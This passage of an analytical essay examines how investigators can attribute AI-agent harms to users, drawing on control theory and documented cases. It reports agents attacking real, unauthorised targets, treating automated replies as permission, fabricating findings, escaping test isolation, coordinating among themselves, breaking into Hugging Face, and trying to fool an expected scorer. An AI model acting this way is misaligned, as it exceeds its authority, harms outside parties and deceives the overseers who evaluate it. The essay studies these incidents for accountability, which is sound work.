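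AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. In a follow-up published in October, it gave Mythos 5 summaries of the work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the rate for the whole exercise.

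AISI ran its September tests entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others will install. The article does not give the number of runs. When AISI tightened the instructions to confine the agent to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

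Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. For an investigator, a user who sets up such a reply has told the agent in advance that it may decide for itself, but has not approved any particular attack.

OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite result. After its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on the security company's blog, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent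 findings, although the system card described them. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both sets of results may well be correct. They suggest that how often a model exceeds its scope depends on the conditions, so an investigator who wants to use a test figure has to compare the test's conditions with those of the case.

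Conditions will differ a good deal in most criminal cases. People who use a public model normally face its filters, which should make such attacks rarer, although a determined criminal may have got around them. AISI's main reservation, according to Help Net Security, is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. It isn't obvious which way this would skew the results.

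All of these agents also started with a hacking task. The tests therefore support an extortionist's claim that the agent attacked firms they never named more strongly than a creditor's claim that it turned from polite reminders to blackmail. They don't show that the creditor is lying, since none of them asked an agent to collect debts. AISI's agents found new means and new targets, but as far as AISI could tell, they were still trying to complete the exercise. Tests built around one fixed goal are not a good way to discover new aims, so how often agents adopt them remains an open question.

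An agent can also do harm outside its limits because somebody described the limits wrongly. In four earlier incidents, a testing company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it. Anthropic searched for further cases, partly by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, and found none of similar severity. The testing company made an honest mistake, but a criminal might lie to an agent, for example by telling it that a company has agreed to a security test. If the agent then breaks in, it has followed its instructions exactly, and the lie is strong evidence that the user directed the break-in.

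### Who can halt an operation, and what halting leaves behind

The power to stop an agent is usually divided. The user can end the session. The provider can suspend the account, unless the user runs the model on their own computer. Other companies can cut off the services that the agent depends on, such as email or payments. They may not be able to reverse what the agent has already done.

The AISI incident shows that a working off-switch may achieve little. AISI ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. For three days the institute could have stopped the agents but didn't know it needed to. The attack on the open-source project failed because a bystander read the code and warned the maintainer, not because of the off-switch.

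Ending the runs didn't remove what the agents had left behind either. AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosts the project, to take it down. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so ending one session would not have ended the operation. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library later removed the package, but by then security scanners had installed it, and the model had used the credentials this exposed to enter a real company's database.

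A provider that sees such activity can suspend the account without knowing whether a person or the model initiated it. OpenAI distinguishes the risk of malicious people using its most capable model from the risk of the model taking unauthorised action, and a suspension stops either. The investigator still has to determine which occurred, and the suspension won't help with that.

What the user did after finding out may help more. Suppose that in the extortion case the agent copied the records at 1:40 and sent the demand at 2:15, and the user read the demand at 7:10 and ended the session. It was too late to prevent the theft or the threat, but the user could still have withdrawn the demand, deleted the records and told the company about its unprotected server. A horrified creditor would probably do at least one of these. A user who ends the session but leaves the demand in place is continuing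 the extortion.

In the weapons debate, being unable to recall a weapon is a reason not to launch it. Likewise, a user who knew before sending 5,000 false invoices that they could not be recalled cannot use that as an excuse.

### An attempt to measure control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to measure human control over military AI agents while they operate. A "Control Quality Score" between 0 and 1 combines six measures:

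- how closely the agent's reading of its instructions matches what the operator meant
- how far corrections change its behaviour
- how far its beliefs differ from the operator's
- how much of its budget for irreversible actions remains
- how recently the operator confirmed a summary of its state
- what share of the agents in a group are responsive and behave consistently

The score equals the lowest of the six measures, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. Moyes had left open in 2016 whether it could. As the score falls, the system restricts the agents in stages. Below 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may do nothing on their own initiative.

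The budget for irreversible actions is the most useful part for civilian cases. Each action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) from 0, fully reversible, to 1. The agent's consumption after *t* actions is the sum ι(*a*₁) + … + ι(*aₜ*), and when this reaches the commander's budget, the agent has to pause until a human authorises it to continue. If sending an email scored 0.1 and making a payment 0.5, a budget of 5 would allow fifty emails or ten payments. This improves on a plain limit on the number of actions, because reading a thousand web pages would use almost none of the budget. However, somebody has to assign the scores, and a user who wanted the agent to run with few pauses could set them all close to zero.

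Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones and offers no field evidence that it works. After 28 minutes, the commander tells the drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the overall score drops to 0.58. By minute 45, the score has recovered to 0.86.

The recovery isn't quite consistent with the rest of the story. The overall score is the lowest of the six measures, so the measure for the remaining budget must have risen from 0.71 at minute 33 to at least 0.86 by minute 45. Since consumption only accumulates, the budget would have had to roughly double in those twelve minutes, and the story mentions no increase. This may be a simple slip, but a score that recovers in this way would hide that the agents had done things nobody could undo. An investigator who finds such a score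 in a provider's records should check how each measure changed over time.

The measure of corrections is also worth using. It divides the change in behaviour that followed a correction by the change the operator wanted, so an ignored order scores 0. If a user told an agent to leave a company alone and it kept sending threats, the failed attempt to stop that part of the operation counts against direction from then on. It counts for much less if the user saw the threats continue and had a button that would have ended the session.

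## Checking whose reasons the system followed and who can answer for it

When an agent ignores a correction, an investigator can see that it was not responding to what its user wanted. But most users seldom correct their agents, so the investigator usually has to ask what the agent would have done if the user had wanted something else. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns that question into a condition of control called tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The paper's second condition, tracing, concerns who can rightly answer for the outcome.

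### What tracking and tracing add to a human in the loop

Like Article 36, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that a person "in the loop" might have too little information to control anything, or might control only the least important parts of the process. Even someone who deliberately starts a system may lack meaningful control if they have no idea what it can do. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so if a government simply names someone as responsible for a machine, courts may refuse to convict that person.

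The two conditions come from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may be unable to act on a reason they fully accept, and someone who has been brainwashed acts on reasons that another person instilled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which a person acts, and apply both conditions to the person and machine together.

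They define tracking by how the system would respond if the circumstances were different, an approach they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would register children at the target if there were any, and would not if there were none. It would also behave differently if the commander's reasons changed. Correct results alone don't prove that a system meets these conditions. In one of their examples, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

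On this account, control depends less on who operated the machine than engineers usually assume. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under tracking, control depends mainly on how far a system's behaviour aligns with its controllers' reasons and varies with them. A user who sleeps through the night can therefore still be in control. The behaviour must vary with the reasons because alignment can be coincidental. If an agent robs a firm, a competitor may be delighted, but the agent would have done the same if the competitor had been horrified, so it was not tracking the competitor's reasons.

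Tracing covers people who had no control at the crucial moment but are responsible for being in that position. The standard example is a drunk driver, whose responsibility for a crash goes back to the decision to drink before driving. With an autonomous system, at least one of the people who design or use it must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does.

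### Immediate instructions and more distant aims

A person usually has several reasons for wanting a system to do something. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arranged these reasons by their distance from the action. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), a self-driving car steers right. The driver wants it to steer right, and also wants to leave the highway, get home, sleep early and do well at work the next day. The nearer reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action.

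An agent may follow a person's immediate reasons but fail to follow the more distant ones. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her professional correspondence an hour. The agent turns down some meetings, and each refusal follows her instructions and makes sense on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring an important part of her job and would have objected to this pattern.

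In a case like this, a user who says "I never wanted that" may be telling the truth even if the agent obeyed every instruction. Checking the instructions one at a time would not reveal the problem. An investigator would need to look at the pattern of the agent's actions and at evidence, dating from before the harm, of what the user cared about.

### How the conditions change for AI agents

Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone can supervise such an agent by watching it. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing the totals afterwards might come too late. Human assistants learn an employer's distant aims from training and conversation, but users can't rely on an agent to learn them this way. The user therefore has to write these aims down beforehand in a "normative agenda" and revise it after inspecting what the agent did.

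An agenda has four kinds of content. For the honest creditor in the extortion case, it might look like this:

- Purpose: collect payment of overdue invoices.
- Boundaries: use only the email account, and write only to the customers' accounts departments.
- Considerations: keep the customers' goodwill, even if some of them pay late.
- Reasons to stop and ask: a customer disputes the debt, or the agent is unsure whether a step is allowed.

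The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does. If the creditor deleted the line about goodwill and the reminders stayed just as polite, the line probably had no effect on them.

Agendas could be useful evidence because they record a user's long-term aims on a known date. But an agenda, like a stated limit, may be insincere. Baum and colleagues accept that users may follow the steps of oversight without taking them seriously, which they call "oversight theatre", and say that their framework only makes this easier to notice.

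The paper also revises tracing so that it leads to the person who set the agenda, rather than to an operator who could have foreseen the particular harm. Even if this person did nothing wrong, they owe the people affected an explanation, an obligation the paper calls strict moral answerability. One obvious objection is that nobody should have to answer for something they could not have foreseen. The paper replies that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. If they took reasonable ones, the explanation may clear them of blame, but they still owe it.

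### Whether the reasons have to be good ones

Veluwenkamp argues that control requires a system to respond to normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. He distinguishes these from motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move somebody to act. Somebody who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that it is a mistake to treat "reasons" as whatever the user wanted, as the discussion has so far.

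His argument draws on the theories of responsibility from which tracking comes. People under the influence of a powerful drug still have beliefs and desires that cause their actions, but we excuse them because they cannot recognise or act on the good reasons for stopping. Control over oneself therefore has to involve good reasons, and so must control over machines if tracking extends the same idea to them.

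The choice between the two readings matters a great deal in cases of misuse, as four versions of the extortion case illustrate.

| What the user wanted and what the agent did | Followed the user's actual reasons? | Followed good reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| A creditor wanted polite reminders, and the agent sent them | Yes | Yes |
| A creditor wanted polite reminders, and the agent blackmailed the customers | No | No |
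| An extortionist wanted blackmail, and the agent carried it out | Yes | No |
| An extortionist wanted blackmail, and the agent refused | No | Yes |

If the user's actual reasons count, the agent that obeyed the extortionist and committed blackmail was fully under the extortionist's control. An investigator would expect that finding, though it sounds odd in a debate that treats meaningful human control as something to protect. If only good reasons count, that agent and the one that turned on the creditor's customers both fail the test. The test then cannot distinguish misuse from an agent acting on its own, and the investigator needs to know which occurred.

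Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already accepted the first result. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view, the attack satisfies both tracking and tracing, and the commander is plainly culpable. They add in a footnote that their account offers no safeguard against "evil human controllers". But they also require a system to track the *relevant* moral reasons, which can be those of designers or legislators as well as users. An agent that refuses to blackmail anyone might be tracking the reasons of its provider or of the public. The last column of the table is surely the better standard for somebody designing an agent.

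A similar difficulty arises in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), which scores a state's control over a hacking operation from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted average of how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, override and later audit it, and how much time it has to intervene. The score must reach 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and R is the required ratio of military advantage to harm. With R at 15, the threshold for a wholly civilian target is 0.98, and even the paper's hypothetical well-governed system scores only 0.91. As a rule about what states may do, this effectively bans such attacks, which may well be right. But an extortionist's victims are also civilians, so by the same threshold hardly any extortionist would count as controlling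 the agent.

### Possible repairs and what they cost

Baum and colleagues accept that the reasons must be normative, but tie them to the user's roles. The research-group head has reasons to protect confidential work because she belongs to an institution and supervises students. This explains why they are *her* reasons and not just good reasons in general. The account suits an employee with a job description, but it covers only people with a suitable role. The norms of an accountant's role forbid embezzlement, so an agent that helped an accountant embezzle would fail tracking. A freelance extortionist has no role with norms that the agent could have followed.

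Another repair would correct the user's factual mistakes but not their values. If an extortionist tells an agent to target a bankrupt firm, believing it is rich, an agent that skips the firm follows the extortionist's reasons better than one that obeys the instruction. This repair fits how people usually delegate, but it lets the investigator credit the user with any step that would have served their aim, even one they would never have thought of and might have rejected.

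Veluwenkamp mentions philosophers who think that all reasons depend on a person's motivations. Some mean the motivations the person would have under ideal conditions, and add that everybody's would then be the same. An idealised extortionist would presumably not want to extort, which brings back the problem with good reasons. Others accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be moral. On their view, the investigator would reach the right answer, but a criminal inquiry would then depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics.

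The most promising way to fix the good-reasons test is to ask which reasons the user and agent together were able to respond to. Fischer and Ravizza require responsible people to be capable of recognising good reasons and acting on them, even if they don't do so. Most extortionists have this capacity and choose not to use it. The investigator can therefore ask whether the operation would have changed if the user had taken the reasons against it seriously. For example, if the extortionist had had second thoughts and told the agent to spare a hospital, an obedient agent would have spared it and a runaway agent would not. The revised test can distinguish these two cases, which the good-reasons test cannot, and it is consistent with Veluwenkamp's point about drugs.

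The test also has drawbacks. The investigator has to judge how an agent would have reacted if the person directing it had changed their mind. A user who launched something irreversible would fail the test from that moment on, although tracing can still connect the harm to the launch. The finding is always about a named person's direction of an operation, so whether the provider should have let the agent respond to such a user needs a separate finding, with good reasons as the standard.

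### A ransom that nobody specified

Agents often fill in details that the user left out. Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a firm's records and demand payment, without saying how much. The agent reads the firm's accounts and insurance policy and asks for £80,000. The user never specified that sum, but it appears to serve the distant aim very well, unlike in the research-group example, where the agent followed instructions and failed the distant aim.

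An act that served the user's aim does not establish tracking, for the same reason that the photograph program's correct answers did not. The agent might have copied £80,000 from an example on a web page and demanded it from everyone. To find out, an investigator would have to change the user's reasons and see whether the demand changed too. This may be possible with the right model and saved data, as when Anthropic replayed an incident from one of AISI's tests.

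The investigator might run the task ten times with the original instruction and ten times with an added sentence asking for small sums that nobody will report to the police. If the demands fell from about £80,000 to about £3,000, the agent was responding to what it read about the user's wishes. If they stayed at £80,000, the sum did not depend on those wishes, even if the user was pleased with it. Reruns are limited because the provider may have changed the model, and because they show how the agent responds to words, which are only evidence of what the user wanted.

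A user's aims may also not be enough to establish whose reasons the agent followed. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons do not always favour a single best action. Extortionists generally want a lot of money and no attention from the police. Demands of £500 or £5 million might not serve those aims, while any figure from £50,000 to £100,000 might serve them equally well. The agent's choice of a figure within that range does not help the investigator determine whether the user directed the extortion. A demand for £5 million would be better evidence that the agent had stopped following the user's reasons.

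Tracing deals with much of what remains. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the outcome and cannot blame the coin. A user who lets the agent set the ransom is in nearly the same position, except that the person tossing the coin knows every possible outcome and the user may not foresee everything the agent could do. The user is answerable for a surprising sum, but not for a threat against the director's daughter, even if that threat is an effective way to get paid, unless there is evidence that the user expected or would have accepted something of the kind.

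An investigator should therefore rely on a distant aim only if it is fairly specific. "Getting this firm to pay for the return of its records" is narrow enough that some unrequested acts would not serve it.

### Answering without a chain of command

In Article 36's list, accountability meant that particular people would have to answer for an attack. The CCW drafts assume that those people are trained, belong to a responsible chain of command, and serve a state that can investigate them. The philosophical account relies on some of this too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in another footnote that whose reasons a system should track depends on the case, and that one should look at the chain of command to find out.

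Nayak and colleagues explain that international law treats the conduct of a state's organs as the conduct of the state, whether a human or a machine performed the act. If a military cyber unit releases an AI agent, the state therefore has to answer for it even if nobody identifies the officer responsible. A civilian user may be anonymous, untrained and outside any organisation, in which case nobody else has to answer for the agent.

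The philosophical condition of tracing requires only that a suitable person exists, not that anyone can find them, so anonymity is less of an obstacle than the everyday meaning of the word suggests. An extortionist who knew exactly what the agent could do satisfies the condition even if the police never learn their name, while a clerk whose name is on the account may not. Attempts to stay anonymous may even be evidence for one half of the condition. Someone who opens an account with stolen documents before starting an agent probably understands that others would blame them for what follows, although people also conceal their identity for innocent reasons.

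Nayak and colleagues' scheme gives a score of zero for auditing if no log of the agent's actions survives. That is reasonable for a state, which ought to keep logs. But if the scheme were applied to a criminal, wiping the logs would lower the measured degree of control, even though deliberate wiping suggests, if anything, that somebody was in charge.

Lack of training is harder to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can follow the law in that place, whether someone can switch it off at once, whether an enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that generals will manage all this just because official procedures require it. No procedure requires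 anything similar of someone who opens an account with an AI provider, so an investigator cannot assume that users know what their agents can do. Evidence of what a user knew has to come from their history, such as earlier tasks, questions to the agent and warnings they opened.

### The moral crumple zone

Without a chain of command, investigators may blame whoever is easiest to find. Madeleine Clare Elish named one way this goes wrong in her article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car is built to crumple in a collision, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little real control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

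The risk arose in 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Kozlovski lists those whom others have proposed holding responsible, including the designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed such cars on the road, and Uber itself. He argues that just naming the driver or an engineer as responsible would not satisfy tracing. That person would also need proper training for the role and a system that made it feasible to act on their responsibility.

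Delegated crime offers many opportunities for the same mistake. For example, a gang might advertise for someone to "supervise an invoicing assistant" and hire a student at £12 an hour. The gang writes the agent's instructions and chooses the victims. The student opens the account in their own name and clicks "approve" when a request appears. The student's name is the only one in the records, but they have approved hundreds of steps while knowing almost nothing about them. Tracing identifies the gang members instead, because they understand what the agent does and know that people would blame them for it.

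A real culprit could also pretend to be the student, so the investigator should check how the person came to be in that position. If others put them there with a misleading description of the job, they have a good claim to be a crumple zone. They do not if they chose the agent, connected the accounts and then arranged to see as little as possible, because they caused their own ignorance and can no more use it as an excuse than a drunk driver can use drunkenness.

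The provider also has an interest here, because every approval click lets it say that the user decided. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for another. If a user set reasonable limits and the software failed to enforce them, the provider must answer for that failure. A user who directed a theft remains fully answerable for it even if the provider's safeguards were poor.

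### Users who did not understand the agent

Whether tracing reaches a user who didn't understand the agent depends on how much understanding tracing requires. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about this so that it can suit different settings. The requirement might be knowledge of how the system typically behaves, or expert knowledge of how it works inside. For misuse, knowing the typical behaviour must be enough, because someone who uses a tool to cause harm is responsible for that harm even without knowing how the tool works inside.

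Users who type the same words can be asking for different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much, which a crew can rely on only if they know about the error. An agent that sends threats whenever somebody asks it to "be firm" is much like that gauge. An experienced user who types "be firm" has asked for threats, while a newcomer has asked for a stern letter.

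The condition also covers people who were "in the position to understand", which includes a user who could easily have found out and didn't bother. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot should check before takeoff whether the aircraft's systems will allow them to do what they ought to do. If the pilot skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, they are responsible because they skipped it. A user who ignored a clear warning that an agent may break into other people's systems is in a comparable position. But that user is responsible for carelessness, and an investigator should not report it as a decision to break in.

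Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes go further, suggesting that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are their own. This is a sensible concern when training officers. In a criminal inquiry, however, a test based on feelings would favour the least scrupulous users, who may sincerely feel that the AI did everything. The investigator should therefore ask what users could have known about their responsibility and disregard how they felt.

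There are still cases where no single person meets the whole condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A civilian equivalent would be a provider that knows its agent sometimes attacks outsiders but assumes users will supervise it, and a creditor who accepts responsibility for the reminders but believes the agent can only send email. They would call the result a responsibility gap. The gap is narrower under their own wording, because the provider is usually in a position to understand that people will blame it, and a creditor who had read the documentation might have understood the agent.

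Baum and colleagues would deny that there is a gap even then, because the creditor released the agent and could have taken precautions. They seem right that the creditor owes the customers an explanation of how it happened. But this kind of answerability holds regardless of fault, so it is no evidence that the creditor directed the blackmail. It also applies more easily to the creditor, who has the obligations of a business, than to an anonymous extortionist. The framework could cover both if using an agent counted as a role in itself, as driving a car does, with a duty to guard against the harms the agent may cause. An extortionist would then have to answer to the victims like anyone else who releases an agent, and the evidence about tracking would show whether the extortionist had also directed the crime.

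## Applying the checks to documented operations

AI companies have published enough about three operations for us to apply these checks to them. Spies ran the first and an extortionist ran the second. The third, which nobody had asked for, began during a test at OpenAI.

### An espionage campaign against thirty organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently,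 while people mostly set up the attacks and gave permission at certain points.

| Stage | The model's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing organisations | Very little | Entered each target |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses | Gave the general direction |
| Breaking in | Prepared and tested a method, then reported | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and chose where to try them | Reviewed credentials and authorised their use |
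| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |

People therefore chose the organisations, but the model largely chose which systems to enter inside each one.

Accounts of the case often give a figure of four to six human decision points per campaign. The full report describes the kinds of decision but doesn't give that count. It also uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target, so the figure could mean four to six decisions in total or four to six for each of 30 organisations. The second reading would make 120 to 180, although most of the attacks failed and probably never reached the later decisions.

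The model took some consequential steps between the operators' decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, it worked in a database for two to six hours, copied password data and created a backdoor account for later access before an operator reviewed the results and approved what to take. A company would object to a backdoor even if nothing else followed. An operator who had authorised the use of stolen credentials may well have expected one, but Anthropic doesn't report a decision about it. Anthropic's account is also unclear about how often operators had to authorise the use of credentials. In one passage, authorisation is a general condition for moving through a network, while in another it is required only for particularly sensitive systems.

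The approvals that Anthropic does describe look like real decisions. In its examples, an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing findings before a break-in and 5 to 20 minutes before the final choice of data. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 2,400 words in ten minutes, so the operators could have read a summary but not the raw results.

Whether they knew what they were approving then depended on the summaries, which were unreliable. The model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic concludes that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully. This is some evidence that they would have refused a bad proposal, because people who have to check for false findings can't sensibly accept every proposal. An actual refusal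 would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't describe any.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, also reports that the operators reviewed and approved a summary before data left the network. But the entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it adds little independent support.

Some outside researchers doubted that the model had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's own description of the operation gives further reasons for caution. Anthropic cites the operation's speed, which reached several requests per second, as proof of autonomy. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but ordinary scanning software is fast too, and the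 group relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools. The group had also written a framework around the model that tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Some of the model's apparent independence may therefore have been conventional software carrying out choices people had made earlier.

The finding doesn't depend on whether the doubters are right. If they are, people did more of the work than Anthropic estimated, which strengthens the case for human direction.

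The evidence on the remaining checks is thinner. The operators could hold back an attack by withholding permission, but Anthropic mentions no limits on time or the number of actions. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, but the bans could not undo everything because the group had apparently given other teams its access to some networks. The model's choices fit the aim of gathering intelligence, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it pursued an aim of its own. Anthropic names a type of sponsor but no individuals who must answer for the operation, and it has not published its evidence for the attribution.

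An investigator could conclude with high confidence that people directed the attacks on these organisations and the theft of their data. Confidence should be moderate that people directed the model's entry into particular systems, and low that they directed steps such as the backdoor. These judgements assume that Anthropic's account is accurate. The most useful missing evidence is the text of the approval requests and the operators' replies.

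### An extortionist who let the model set the price

The second case resembles the case of the invented ransom that nobody specified. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked by Anthropic as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

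According to Anthropic, Claude decided how best to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands to put psychological pressure on each victim. It also analysed the stolen financial records to determine an appropriate ransom. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes slightly different wording, in which Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions. The difference matters to an investigator because "allowed" implies that somebody had delegated the decisions to Claude.

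The report gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 for the demands in one passage and describes them as occasionally exceeding $500,000 in another. The sums varied with the victims' finances, which suggests that the model was not just copying a figure. But the tracking test depends on whether the model would have set lower demands if the criminal had wanted to attract less attention, and the sums don't show that.

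It is also unclear whether the model set the ransoms or only proposed them. For each victim it drew up a "profit plan" with several ways to make money, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or extorting the people whose details were in it. Anthropic's published example ends with a recommendation, which suggests that a person was meant to choose among the options. But Anthropic labels the example as simulated, so it is weak evidence of what happened with any particular victim.

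This gap would matter most to the individuals. Suppose a charity's donor received a threat. The criminal had decided to extort organisations, but a threat to a donor has a different victim and causes a different kind of harm. To attribute it to the criminal, an investigator would want evidence that the criminal had selected that option, or had at least read the plan and let the model continue.

Who chose the target organisations is less clear than in the espionage campaign. The model scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, and Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. The criminal may never have thought about a particular hospital before the model got in. But they had written standing instructions with preferred methods and priorities for choosing victims, and they wanted money from whoever proved vulnerable. As with a fraudulent advertisement, the check should be applied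 to that general decision rather than the choice of each victim.

Anthropic doesn't report any approval points, and in one simulated exhibit the user has turned confirmations off. Anthropic also reports no spending cap, time limit or list of organisations to leave alone. The victims included emergency services, which suggests that the criminal had ruled out few targets. The lack of reported limits is weak evidence that the criminal did not mind whom the model harmed.

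Anthropic's August report on the case stressed the model's tactical and strategic decisions. In November, when explaining what was new about the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans in the earlier operation had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal directed each intrusion but let the model decide which data to take and how much money to demand. Still, someone who read only the August report might have concluded that the model was in charge.

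An investigator could say with high confidence that the criminal directed the extortion. Someone who wants large payments and lets a model calculate them is also answerable for the sums. The investigator should have low confidence about who chose each set of stolen files, and has too little evidence to attribute threats against individuals to anyone. The missing evidence includes the criminal's replies to the profit plans, any changes they made to the ransom notes, and the notes that victims actually received.

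### The intrusion that nobody requested

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Some of them found a way to leave messages in an internal store of software packages, and some got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

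OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

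The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper that describes the test and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the calculated flags would have earned full marks. The agents did not know this, so they tried to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how that scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that a lesser motive was to look for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, which early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), had described as the agents' aim.

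No human decided on any consequential step against Hugging Face. People appear to have directed the activity only in the broadest sense, in that OpenAI started the test. The test never mentioned Hugging Face, so starting it was not a decision about that company.

The agents made many decisions. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that derived from this coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for vetoing or halting one another's actions. OpenAI had trained some of its models to collaborate, so the agents may have treated these messages as instructions.

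An approval in such a record may therefore come from another machine. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change an innocuous label. The agent had approval from the board, which consisted of other agents. An AI tool that was helping to review the transcripts suggested that the incident might be less worrying than it looked, partly because of this approval. An investigator who finds "approved" in a log needs to know whether the approval came from a person or a machine, and which one.

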